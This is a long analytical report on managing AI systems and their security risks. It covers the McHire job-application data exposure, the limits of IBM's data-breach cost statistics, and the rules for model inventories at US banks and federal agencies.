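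Some early coverage confused access to millions of records with a leak of them. SecurityWeek corrected the headline of *McDonald’s Chatbot Recruitment Platform Exposed 64 Million Job Applications* because no information had leaked online. Knutsson reports in a Fox News column that Paradox's investigation found no sign of large-scale copying.

Paradox was confident that only the researchers had got into the test account, because its records showed no other login since 2019. That is good evidence about the test account, but someone with an ordinary restaurant account could have exploited the missing check earlier. To rule that out, Paradox would need records of which applications each user had opened.

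### Which check would have caught it

No single practice would reliably have caught both faults, and some versions of each practice would have caught neither.

| Practice | Forgotten account | Missing check on records |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI products only | No | No |
| Inventory with test accounts and retirement dates | Yes, if somebody acted on the date | No |
| Audit of who has access | Yes, if the auditor looked at every account | Probably not |
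| Security test of the chatbot alone | No | No |
| Security test using two restaurants' accounts | Perhaps | Yes |

An ordinary AI inventory would have listed McHire once, correctly marked as in use. The test account was a login inside McHire, so it would have needed its own entry with an owner and a retirement date. A retirement date in 2020 would have prompted somebody to close the account. Instead, it went unused for about six years, and Paradox conceded that it "should have been decommissioned".

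Test systems are easy to leave off a list because teams create them for a short job, often before launch, and no customer complains when they stop being useful. They can still be connected to live data or to other systems. Microsoft (2024) described how attackers got into its network through an old test account that had no second login step. They used a password spray, trying a few passwords on a large number of accounts. TechTarget's article *Microsoft* dates the first access to November 2023 and describes how the attackers, a group linked to Russian intelligence, reached senior leaders' email. Microsoft discovered them on 12 January. The breach didn't involve an AI system, but it shows that a forgotten test account can lead to real harm, even at a company with far more security staff than Paradox.

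An access audit could also have caught the McHire account. The auditor would list every account in the login system and check who owned it, when they had last used it and whether they still needed it. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, Ermis Catevatis, a security architect at another hiring-software company, lists such reviews and automatic locking of unused accounts among the controls that McHire lacked.

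Even then, the auditor might have treated the account as a minor problem, because it appeared to give its user control of just a pretend restaurant with no real applicants. Only a test of the software would have shown that the account could open everyone's applications.

Paradox (2019) announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. When Krebs on Security asked how it had passed with such a password in use, Paradox replied that its contractors had not had to meet the same standards as its own staff at the time. This suggests a gap in the rules, but it is weak evidence that audits can't find forgotten accounts. The account was last used in 2019, so it may still have been in use during the audits. A buyer who relied on the announcement in 2025 would have had no information from it about the six years since.

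A security test had the best chance of finding the missing check, but Paradox wrote that "none of our penetration tests previously identified the issue". Krebs on Security describes these tests as annual and takes "the issue" to mean the test account. The tests missed both problems, but "the issue" more likely means the missing check, which Paradox describes just before that sentence.

Paradox didn't explain why. The testers may have relied too much on automated tools. CISA warns that some of these can't detect this type of fault, and that others need special configuration. A tool that requests an applicant's record and gets one back may treat the response as normal, because it has no information about which restaurant the person applied to. CISA advises testing with users who have different levels of access. For McHire, a tester could have logged in as one restaurant and requested another's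 applicants. The testers may also have examined only the public pages, where Carroll and Curry found nothing useful either.

Testing the AI more thoroughly would not have helped. *Data leak at McDonald's and the AI company Paradox commissioned for recruitment*, from heise online, confirms that the researchers found no direct way to attack the chatbot through manipulated requests. A company that tested only the chatbot, Olivia, could have found no problems while the page behind it exposed applicants' phone numbers.

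### What the restaurant, McDonald's and Paradox could each see

Three parties shared responsibility for McHire. Paradox built and ran it, McDonald's head office provided it to the restaurants, and the restaurants used it to hire people. A restaurant could have listed the product, its supplier and the data it collected, but it could not see Paradox's test account. Head office had little more chance of seeing the account, because it bypassed McDonald's single sign-on.

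McDonald's called the fault an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider". Paradox accepted responsibility, consistent with its chief operating officer's 2019 statement that companies storing data with a cloud provider are still responsible for the security of their own applications.

Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, agrees that Paradox had the first duty of care but argues that McDonald's should have required proof before launch that no default passwords remained. Adam Pilton, an adviser at a security company, says such failures often happen because the buyer and the supplier each assume the other will change the password.

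There is no evidence of that misunderstanding here. Paradox's team used the account, and only Paradox could easily have closed it or added the missing check. Neal Ziring, technical director for cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in an NSA announcement that faults of this kind are difficult to mitigate once a customer is running the software, so developers need to build in the checks. McDonald's had the narrower responsibility of finding out whether its supplier had built them in.

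### What a buyer can demand by contract

Today's General Counsel's *AI Hiring Bot at McDonald’s Exposes Applicants’ Data* recommends checks on suppliers, security audits and clear contractual duties to protect data. The McHire case suggests some more specific terms:

- Every three months, the supplier provides a list of all accounts that can reach the buyer's data, including test accounts and those of its own staff, with each one's owner and last login.
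- The supplier closes accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, and requires a second login step for the rest.
- Test accounts can't open real people's records.
- Before launch and after major changes, an independent tester checks whether one customer can open another's records. The buyer gets the report, including a description of what the tester left out.
- The supplier publishes a security contact and tells the buyer about serious faults within a fixed time.

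The supplier should export the list of accounts from its login system. If its staff write the list from memory, they will leave out the accounts they have forgotten, which are the ones the buyer most needs to know about.

The buyer may also want the right to run its own tests. CISA says customers of hosted software can consider this if they have the resources, but notes that a test may interfere with the supplier's service. It advises them to ask their lawyers what they may test, and this is easier to settle before signing the contract.

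The security contact would have helped in this case, because Carroll and Curry found no public address for reporting the fault and had to email people at random. Paradox later promised a contact address and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Communications of the ACM reported later in 2025 that neither was under way, although Paradox's statement had already included an email address for its security team.

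These terms work only if somebody enforces them. McDonald's said it would "continue to hold" its suppliers to its data protection standards, which implies that it already had standards when the test account was open. Buyers too small to insist on such terms can still ask the questions and choose a supplier that answers them.

A contract also needs to cover a change in the supplier's ownership. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, completed its purchase of Paradox on 1 October 2025, three months after the researchers' report (Workday, 2025). Customers then had to update the supplier's name in their inventories and had good reason to ask whether Workday had reviewed the old login accounts.

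### An AI incident with an ordinary cause

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes this case. The machine-written summary in *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025) attributes the exposure to weak login details. Both faults lay in ordinary web software and could have occurred on a recruitment site that used a standard form instead of a chatbot. Anyone who cites counts of AI incidents as evidence that models are dangerous should therefore check what went wrong in each one.

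The distinction matters less to a company deciding what to test, because a leaked phone number does an applicant the same harm whether or not the model was at fault. AI products may also collect more data for an intruder to find. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* makes this argument about another company, which had left databases of chatbot conversations open. It describes a familiar fault made worse by the practice of recording every interaction. The software around other AI products has had ordinary faults too. The security start-up CodeWall (2026) reported that its AI agent had broken into the consultancy McKinsey's internal chatbot platform through weaknesses that included an IDOR. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from publicising such cases.

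Nobody has published evidence that a launch deadline, a tight budget or a calculation about costs played a part in Paradox's failure to close the McHire test account, and simple forgetfulness would explain it just as well. Paradox said the incident was limited to one client, but its poor password habits extended beyond the test account. According to Krebs on Security, malware stole hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's personal device in June 2025. The developer had at some point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked, and the theft isn't evidence that anyone opened those customers' records.

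One case also can't show how common such faults are. OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that studies software security, ranked broken access control as the most serious risk to web applications. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one weakness of this kind. That figure covers more than 2.8 million applications of all sorts, so it isn't a rate for AI products. It is probably also too low, because it comes largely from automated tests, which can miss a fault like McHire's.

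## What IBM's breach studies show about the cost of neglect

A single case like McHire can't show what badly protected AI costs companies in general. IBM's annual study of data breaches covers about 600 organisations at a time, and since 2025 it has included questions about their own AI. In both editions with these questions, more than nine in ten of the organisations that reported a breach of their AI lacked proper access controls for it. IBM treats this as evidence that neglect leads to breaches, but that is hard to establish from a study in which every organisation had a breach.

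### How the study prices a breach

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, recruits organisations that have had a data breach and interviews people who know what happened and what it cost. IBM sponsors the study, analyses the answers and publishes the results. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, whose breaches happened between March 2024 and February 2025. The 2026 edition draws on 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations with breaches in the following 12 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's detailed analysis, *Policy without control* (2026).

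IBM counts an event as a breach if it potentially puts confidential records at risk, even if nobody steals them. The study leaves out very small and very large breaches. The breaches included in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The exposure at McHire would have been far too large to include.

Ponemon bases the costs on interviewees' estimates rather than company accounts. Interviewees mark their estimates on a number line, which helps keep exact figures confidential. The study adds up four kinds of cost.

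| Kind of cost | What it includes | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Response afterwards | Help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Telling customers and regulators | $0.39 million |

These costs add up to the 2025 average of $4.44 million. The lost-business figure is probably the least certain, because it depends on guessing how much the customers who left would have spent. The total also leaves out losses that customers bear.

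A company estimating its expected loss can use IBM's study for the cost of a breach but not for how likely one is, because the study includes only companies that had a breach.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| Result | 2025 | 2026 | Share of which organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident involving the organisation's own AI | 13% | 21% | All in the study |
| Lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% | Those with such an incident |
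| No AI governance policy in place | 63% | 68% | All in the study |
| Incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% | All in the study |

The second row covers far fewer organisations than the others, because it includes only those that had an incident involving their own AI, about 78 in 2025 and about 126 in 2026. About two of them had proper access controls in 2025 and about ten did in 2026, so the fall from 97% to 92% in the share without such controls is too small to count as progress.

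Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, though it tries to match them on industry, size and location. IBM says it chose the sample by judgement, so margins of error don't apply. It also believes the sample favours organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. Some of the changes in the table may come from the choice of organisations.

A broader definition of an AI incident may also explain part of the rise from 13% to 21%. In announcing the 2026 results, IBM (2026) said the two most common causes were compromised software connected to the AI and wrongly configured cloud services that affected AI systems, at 27% each. The five types of AI incident in the 2025 report do not include the cloud category. If organisations with only a cloud problem would have answered no in 2025, the comparable figure for 2026 could be as low as 15%.

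IBM describes the shadow AI figure as a share of breaches, but the 2025 question was whether the organisation had "experienced a security incident involving shadow AI", not whether that incident was the breach Ponemon was pricing. An organisation could have answered yes because of a minor, unrelated incident. The figure more than doubled in a year, which may reflect more shadow AI, more awareness of it, or both.

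The share of organisations without a finished governance policy rose because more were still writing one (33%, up from 22%), while the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%. The share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%. In ISACA's polls, formal policies became more common over roughly the same period, though among different organisations.

Summaries of the study sometimes attach these percentages to the wrong group. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), for example, applies the 68% to organisations with an AI incident, but the figure covers every organisation in the study. It therefore doesn't show that victims of AI breaches are less likely than others to have a policy.

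### Whether AI breaches cost more

In IBM's 2025 results, breaches that involved an attack on the organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, only $20,000 more than the average for all breaches. When IBM (2025) announced the results, it said ungoverned systems were "more likely to be breached" and "more costly when they are", but this small difference gives little support to the claim about cost.

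The gap looks larger in 2026. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) gives an average cost of $5.33 million for AI-related incidents and $4.70 million for breaches that didn't involve AI, a difference of $630,000, or 13%. Kiteworks, which sells software that controls which data AI systems can use, presents the $5.33 million as the cost for a group of organisations, 92% of which lacked access controls.

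That description is probably wrong. If 21% of breaches cost $5.33 million and the rest cost $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million, but IBM reported $4.99 million. An average that high would require about 46% of breaches to be in the more expensive group. That group may therefore include shadow AI incidents, which 43% of organisations reported and which cost $5.39 million on average. Either way, Kiteworks compares breaches with and without AI, not AI breaches with and without access controls, so the $630,000 difference doesn't measure the cost of missing controls.

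Shadow AI has the clearest link with higher breach costs, but IBM has published two very different figures for the increase. In 2025, a breach involving shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average breach. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more for a breach than those with little or none. This larger gap may partly reflect other differences between the organisations, since those with a lot of shadow AI may also be bigger or have more complicated systems.

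The most expensive type of attack in 2026 was model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. It cost an average of $6.07 million. Prompt injection cost $5.89 million. Compromises of connected software, which were among the most common AI incidents, cost $4.37 million, less than the average breach. These averages are based on few cases. The two most common types each affected about 34 organisations, so the figure for model inversion comes from no more than about 34.

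IBM's 2026 headline said AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average. In these breaches the attacker used AI, mostly to impersonate someone or to write malware, so even a company with no AI of its own could be a victim. The figure therefore has nothing to do with how well a company looks after its AI. Security Management's headline wrongly gave $6 million as the average for all breaches.

IBM may also have overstated how often AI incidents compromise data. In its 2025 report, IBM said 60% of them did. The report's chart shows that 31% of the affected organisations had unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29% had a loss of data integrity, which add up to 60%. But organisations could choose both answers, so if IBM added the two figures, the true share could be as low as 31%.

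### The figures on audits and testing

According to ComplexDiscovery, five of the six AI governance controls that the study measured in both years became less common.

| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before AI goes into use | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance frameworks | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
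| Adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers | 22% | 25% |

The 2025 percentages cover only the 37% of organisations that had an AI governance policy. Of all the organisations studied, about 13% had a policy and regular audits for unapproved AI, and 8% had a policy and adversarial testing. Some organisations without a policy may also have run audits or tests, but the chart doesn't include them.

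ComplexDiscovery and Security Management both treat the 2026 percentages as covering all organisations. If that is correct, the two columns aren't comparable, and the controls may have become more common. If the 2026 figures again cover only organisations with a policy, audits fell from 13% to 9% of the whole sample, while adversarial testing stayed at 8%. The one apparent improvement would then come from a smaller group of organisations with policies.

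The 2025 report also has a chart labelled as covering breaches that involved an AI model. It shows that 32% of organisations regularly audited their models and 23% did adversarial testing. The text beside the chart attributes these figures to breached organisations in general, so it isn't clear which group they describe.

If the chart's label is right, 23% of organisations with an AI incident tested their AI, compared with 22% of organisations with a governance policy. If testing prevented many incidents, we would expect a lower rate among the organisations that had one. But companies that use AI heavily may both test more and give attackers more targets, and some organisations may have started testing only after their incident. The comparison doesn't support the idea that testing prevented breaches, but it doesn't show that testing is useless either.

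IBM also estimates how various practices relate to the cost of a breach. In 2025, security testing by simulated attack was associated with costs $184,109 below the average, and an AI governance policy with costs $147,097 below it. The testing figure covers all of an organisation's software, not only its AI. IBM looked at each practice separately, so a company that uses several can't add up the savings.

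The 2025 report gives no figure for AI inventories. The closest result is from the 2026 study, where poor visibility into the number and location of applications was associated with breach costs $201,165 above the average. That figure covers ordinary software as well as AI. The result fits the argument that companies need a list of what they run, but a company with poor records may have many other weaknesses that make a breach expensive.

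### A base-rate check on the 92%

The finding that 92% of organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls means little without the share of all organisations in the study that lacked them. If that share was also 92%, organisations with an AI incident were no more likely to lack these controls than the others.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives a possible base rate. Only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data, so 60% apparently did not. Scaled to 1,000 organisations, the figures look like this:

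| | Without access controls | With access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Had an AI incident | 193 | 17 | 210 |
| Incident rate | 32% | 4% | 21% |

The 193 organisations are 92% of the 210 that had an incident. On these numbers, organisations without access controls were nearly eight times as likely to have had an AI incident as those with them.

The denominators seem to allow this calculation, because ComplexDiscovery describes the 40% as a share of all breached organisations. A bigger problem is that the two figures seem to define access controls differently. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a corrected reprint of the ComplexDiscovery analysis, the 92% lacked *proper* access controls, which include role-based access and a second login step. The 40% reported using access controls, apparently of any kind. A company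 that protects its chatbot with just a password could therefore fall into both groups.

If so, more than 60% of the sample lacked proper controls, and the true ratio is smaller. The result changes quickly with the base rate:

| Share of all organisations without proper controls | Incident rate without them | Incident rate with them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 4% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 28% | 6% | 4.9 |
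| 80% | 24% | 8% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 21% | 17% | 1.3 |
| 92% | 21% | 21% | 1.0 |

Another mismatch would make the calculated rate too low. A company that runs no AI can't have an AI incident, but it would still count among the 60% without controls. If 100 of the 600 organisations without controls had no AI, the incident rate for the other 500 would be 39%, not 32%.

The lower rate also depends on very few organisations. The 17 in the scaled table correspond to about ten real ones, so ten misclassified answers would be enough to double the rate to 8%. The eightfold ratio is too uncertain to quote as a finding, but the figures suggest a real difference unless nearly every organisation in the study lacked proper controls.

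A similar check isn't possible for 2025, because IBM's report gives no worldwide base rate. Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) reports that 37% of the Indian organisations had AI access controls. But only about 54 of the 600 organisations were Indian, and practices elsewhere may have differed.

### Why even a correct ratio would not prove cause

IBM's 2026 report goes beyond its numbers to say that identity controls have not kept pace with the spread of AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes its conclusion that "The outcome is predictable". IBM sells identity and data security products, and its article on the 2026 results ends by promoting some of them. This commercial interest is a reason to look for other explanations, though IBM's claim may still be true.

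Studying only breached organisations can create a ratio of this size even if access controls do nothing. Suppose 1,000 large companies all have AI access controls and 12,000 small companies have none. Every company has the same 2% chance of an AI breach, but the large companies suffer many more breaches of other kinds.

| | Large companies, with controls | Small companies, without controls |
|---|---|---|
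| Companies | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| AI breach | 20 (2%) | 240 (2%) |
| Other breach only | 480 | 510 |
| Total in a study of breached companies | 500 | 750 |
| AI breaches as a share of that total | 4% | 32% |

A study of these 1,250 breached companies would reproduce all three of IBM's figures, even though the controls made no difference to any company's risk. About 21% would have had an AI breach, 92% of those would lack controls, and 60% of the whole sample would lack them.

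This example is extreme, since the large companies are about 11 times as likely as the small ones to have another kind of breach. The opposite error is also possible, and could make the controls look less useful than they are. Companies that protect their AI well may protect everything else well too, and so rarely appear in the study. AI incidents may then make up a larger share of the few breaches they do have. Ponemon would need to include companies without a breach to find out which error is larger.

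Careful companies also differ from careless ones in ways unrelated to access controls. A company that requires a second login step for its AI probably also installs security updates promptly and checks its suppliers. If it has fewer AI incidents, any of these habits could be the reason. The number of AI systems also matters, because a company with 200 hastily launched systems has more chances to have an incident or forget a control than a company with two.

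Hindsight could also raise the 92%. Before a leak, Northmoor's head of customer service would probably say that the shop's chatbot had access controls, because customers must log in. After the chatbot gave out a stranger's address, the same person would admit that it lacked proper ones. For some kinds of incident, "lacked proper access controls" mostly just describes what went wrong. Organisations with no known AI incident had less reason to examine their controls so strictly.

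Missed incidents would probably push the result in the opposite direction. A company without access controls may also lack good records of who used its AI, so it could have an incident and never notice. In 2025, 13% of organisations said they had had an incident involving their own AI, and another 8% didn't know whether they had. If all the unsure organisations had had one, the 2025 rate would have been 21%, the same as the 2026 figure.

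Access controls very likely prevent some breaches. The best reason to think so is how they work, as the missing check at McHire showed. IBM's figures are consistent with this, but they can't measure how many breaches such checks prevent or how much money they save.

An insurer could get closer to an answer by asking applicants for cyber insurance which AI systems they run, when they last tested them and which access controls they use. It would have this information before any breach, and could compare later claims among similar companies with and without each control. The data would also include companies that never had a breach, though it would still omit incidents that nobody noticed.

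## Compulsory inventories in banks and US federal agencies

Most companies can decide whether to list their AI systems, but US banks and federal agencies have had less choice. Since 2011, supervisors have expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, and a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Most of the agencies' early lists had gaps or errors, and the Federal Reserve, which helped write the guidance for banks, let a list of its own models go out of date.

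### What supervisors asked of banks

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7 by bankers, on model risk management, the practice of listing, validating and monitoring models to keep bad estimates from leading to bad decisions. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A machine-learning system that scores loan applicants fits this definition, but a chatbot that produces text might not.

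The FDIC (2024), another federal bank supervisor, has the full text on its website. According to the text, an inventory should cover models in use, under development or recently retired, and one named party should maintain it for the whole bank. Most of the suggested contents, such as each model's purpose, inputs, last update and validation dates, resemble the entry for Northmoor's chatbot. Banks should also record any exceptions to policy, so the inventory shows when a manager has skipped a step.

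Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and suits its use. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, don't use it and have no stake in the result. They mainly check whether the model's estimates are right, so a validated model may still need a security test to see whether an attacker could get in.

The supervisors also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, knowledge and influence to get a model changed. They said validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers, and control staff should be able to restrict a model's use. Many AI reviewers elsewhere lack that power, according to EY's March poll.

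SR 11-7 was guidance, not a law, and the pressure to follow it came from examiners who visited banks and asked to see their model inventories. The FDIC (2005) described such visits six years before SR 11-7, saying that its examiners typically reviewed a bank's inventory "for accuracy and completeness".

### One model from listing to retirement

Suppose an invented bank, Calderbrook, starts building a model in January 2022 to estimate a small business's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year. Under SR 11-7, the model goes on the bank's inventory before it is finished. The head of small-business lending owns the model, and the inventory entry gives its purpose, data sources and a validation date planned for June.

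The validator works in another department and gets no bonus for new loans. She reads the developers' evidence, compares the model with a simpler one, and changes the inputs slightly to see how much the estimates move. For most businesses they hardly move. But the training data contained very few new businesses, and for one that opened last year, a 1% fall in reported sales raises the estimated chance of default from 4% to 11%.

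This is a significant deficiency, so the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the developers fix it. Calderbrook approves the model for businesses at least two years old and leaves newer ones to loan officers. The bank records this restriction in the inventory, where an auditor can later compare it with the loans the bank made.

Monitoring starts on the first day of use. Calderbrook records how often loan officers override the model, because frequent overrides can mean that the model needs rebuilding. After a year, the bank compares the model's estimates with actual defaults. The model predicted that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) would default, but 96 did. If the 3% estimate were right and defaults were independent, the total would usually fall between 45 and 75.

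The bank finds that interest rates have risen well above any in the training data. The developers build a new version, and the validator tests both versions against the same real outcomes before the new one replaces the old. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, even without such a change in conditions.

The old version stays on the inventory, listed as recently retired. The guidance doesn't describe how to shut a model down, so Calderbrook would need its own procedure for closing logins and data connections. Internal auditors check whether the validator's work was done on time and whether the inventory is accurate and complete, but they don't repeat that work.

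### The guidance now in force

On 17 April 2026, the three supervisors replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas but is less demanding.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve and OCC supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or most rule-based software |
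| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Retired models | On the inventory | Not mentioned |
| Review | At least once a year | Varies with the model |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The new guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner can therefore no longer criticise a bank just because its inventory falls short of the guidance, though supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the supervisors also withdrew the model risk booklet from the OCC's handbook for examiners.

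A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI are still covered. Banks should use their ordinary risk management to decide how to control anything the guidance doesn't cover. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents, which could lead to new guidance.

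There is a reasonable case for the narrower approach. A small bank with a few simple models doesn't need the same paperwork as a global bank, and validators who spend less time on spreadsheets have more time for models that could cause large losses. Leaving out agents is harder to justify, because, as the OCC has told its own examiners, even a simple rules-based agent can be risky if it can start transactions. The new guidance excludes such an agent because it is an agent, and probably also because it is rule-based software.

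### The bank with 20,000 models

The definition of a model determines how much work a bank has to do. Deloitte's 2019 survey report mentions a bank with 20,000 models. The example comes from an interview in Deloitte's *A call for transparency and responsibility in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Evert Haasdijk, a senior manager at the firm, said that a bank had recently listed all its models that used "advanced or AI-powered algorithms" and found "a staggering total of 20,000". He did not name the bank, which may not have been American.

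Regulators strictly scrutinised some of these algorithms, such as those for calculating capital. Haasdijk said that most faced no internal or external rules at all, and gave those used for marketing, pricing and accepting new clients as examples. Informa Connect's *Bringing transparency and ethics into artificial intelligence* (2019), an article presenting Deloitte's views, similarly reports that a bank may have several hundred financial risk models under formal control and up to tens of thousands of advanced algorithms that are not. Deloitte sells tools for validating these algorithms, so it benefits if banks find the numbers alarming.

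As a hypothetical example of how the difference affects staffing, suppose a full validation takes 20 working days, an annual review takes two, and each validator works 220 days a year.

| | 500 models | 20,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Validating every model once | 45 years of one person's work | 1,818 years of one person's work |
| Reviewing every model each year | 4.5 full-time staff | 182 full-time staff |

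A bank that counts only its financial risk models can manage with a small team. If it counts every advanced algorithm, it needs 40 times as many people, so managers have a strong reason to define "model" narrowly. But leaving the other 19,500 algorithms out of the count doesn't reduce the harm they can do, such as wrongly rejecting new clients.

The total of 20,000 also depends on how the bank counted. If it used one marketing algorithm in ten countries, with small changes for each, it could have counted one model or ten. The rule in SR 11-7 was to list a variation separately if it needed its own validation.

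A bank can avoid much of the problem by using a broad definition for the list and a narrow one for the expensive checks. It would record all 20,000 algorithms briefly, rate how much damage each could do, and validate the few hundred that matter most. The 2026 guidance allows something similar for the models it covers. If a bank judges a model immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

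### What auditors found in the federal lists

Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, required US federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with each other and publish them. It exempted classified and sensitive uses, and research and development. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the first lists in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

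GAO examined 23 agencies. Twenty reported a total of 1,241 AI uses, only about 200 of them in operation, and the other three reported none. GAO compared each list with the official instructions and found that only five of the 20 were comprehensive.

| Problem | Extent |
|---|---|
| No stage given, such as planned or in use | 346 entries |
| A stage that was not among the official choices | 151 entries |
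| Research uses that did not belong on the list | 277 entries at nine agencies |
| Entries that were not AI | Two agencies, including 15 entries at the State Department |
| Duplicate names | Four agencies |

More than a quarter of the entries therefore didn't show whether the system was running, which is among the first things a security team would want to know. Some mistakes were less serious, such as when the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage because none of the official choices fitted and the form had no "other" option.

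GAO's method was much better at finding wrong entries than missing ones. The auditors started from the lists, looked for obvious errors and questioned officials, so they would probably have missed an AI system that no one had reported. The five good lists were complete in the sense that every entry had the required information, but they may still have left out some systems.

The inventories could miss systems that an agency's employees use but the agency does not own. In 2021, GAO looked at 20 agencies that employed law enforcement officers and owned or used facial recognition systems. Most did not track their employees' use of systems that belonged to outsiders, such as state police or private companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking this use, and ten had done so by November 2023.

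### The current rules and the latest count

Congress later made the inventory a legal requirement, and the White House budget office, OMB, sets the details. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, which lists the central bank's own uses, says OMB's current memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to compile and publish an inventory at least once a year. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* notes that the requirement has "limited exceptions".

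The latest combined list, published on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), but only 1,818 of these were in operation or on trial. FedScoop reports that agencies had already retired about 9% of the uses, and that the list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

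News reports also differ on how fast the total grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%. The difference comes from the starting figure. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 2,133 uses as of 23 January 2025, and the rise from there to 3,611 is 69%. The 1,757 apparently comes from an earlier version of that inventory, so revisions alone added 376 uses, or 21%.

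Some of the growth may also come from more agencies reporting, since the 2024 list had 41 submissions. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed the same 11 agencies and found that their reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The totals don't show whether these agencies adopted a lot more AI in a year or became better at reporting what they had.

### Why compulsory lists go wrong

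One problem is that agencies define AI differently. GAO's 2023 report lists six federal definitions. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) mentions functions such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement. NIST's covers any engineered system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Tax software that follows fixed rules might count as AI under NIST's definition but not under the EPA's, so two careful officials could produce different inventories of the same systems.

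The agencies also report on themselves. Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. An official in a central office may send a form to 50 teams and be unable to tell which of them forgot something. The teams gain little from answering carefully, because the form takes time now and mostly benefits other people later.

Exemptions keep some systems out of inventories deliberately and others by accident. The 277 research uses were listed partly because of staff errors, but State Department officials said they included theirs because they expected the projects to go into use. Wrongly omitted systems are harder to spot. If a team correctly leaves out an experiment and colleagues start relying on it six months later, somebody has to remember that the exemption no longer applies.

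An accurate entry can soon become outdated. If Northmoor had made its list every January, its chatbot's October change of model and permissions would have gone unrecorded for three months. The Environmental Protection Agency published its 2025 list on 10 February 2026 and has since posted files dated April and May, according to the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), so anyone who downloaded the first version may now have an outdated one. Some agencies also don't give their uses permanent ID numbers, so a reader can't tell whether this year's "document summary tool" is the same as last year's.

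Finally, an agency loses little if its list is poor. GAO can recommend changes but can't fine anyone. When GAO reported, OMB, which sets the rules for the other agencies, was more than two years past a legal deadline for issuing guidance on buying and using AI. The Small Business Administration told GAO it had no AI uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that it needed to classify its high-impact uses better. The earlier answer may have been true at the time, but the agency still had basic work to do almost six years after the order.

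### What an outside check adds

Banks under SR 11-7 and federal agencies both had to keep lists, but they faced different checks.

| | Banks, 2011 to April 2026 | Federal agencies | Most private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who expects a list | Bank supervisors | Congress and the White House | Nobody, unless a customer asks |
| Who checks it | Internal auditors and visiting examiners | GAO and inspectors general, occasionally | Internal auditors, if the company asks them to |
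| Possible result of a bad list | Criticism from a supervisor | A published recommendation | Usually nothing, until an incident |
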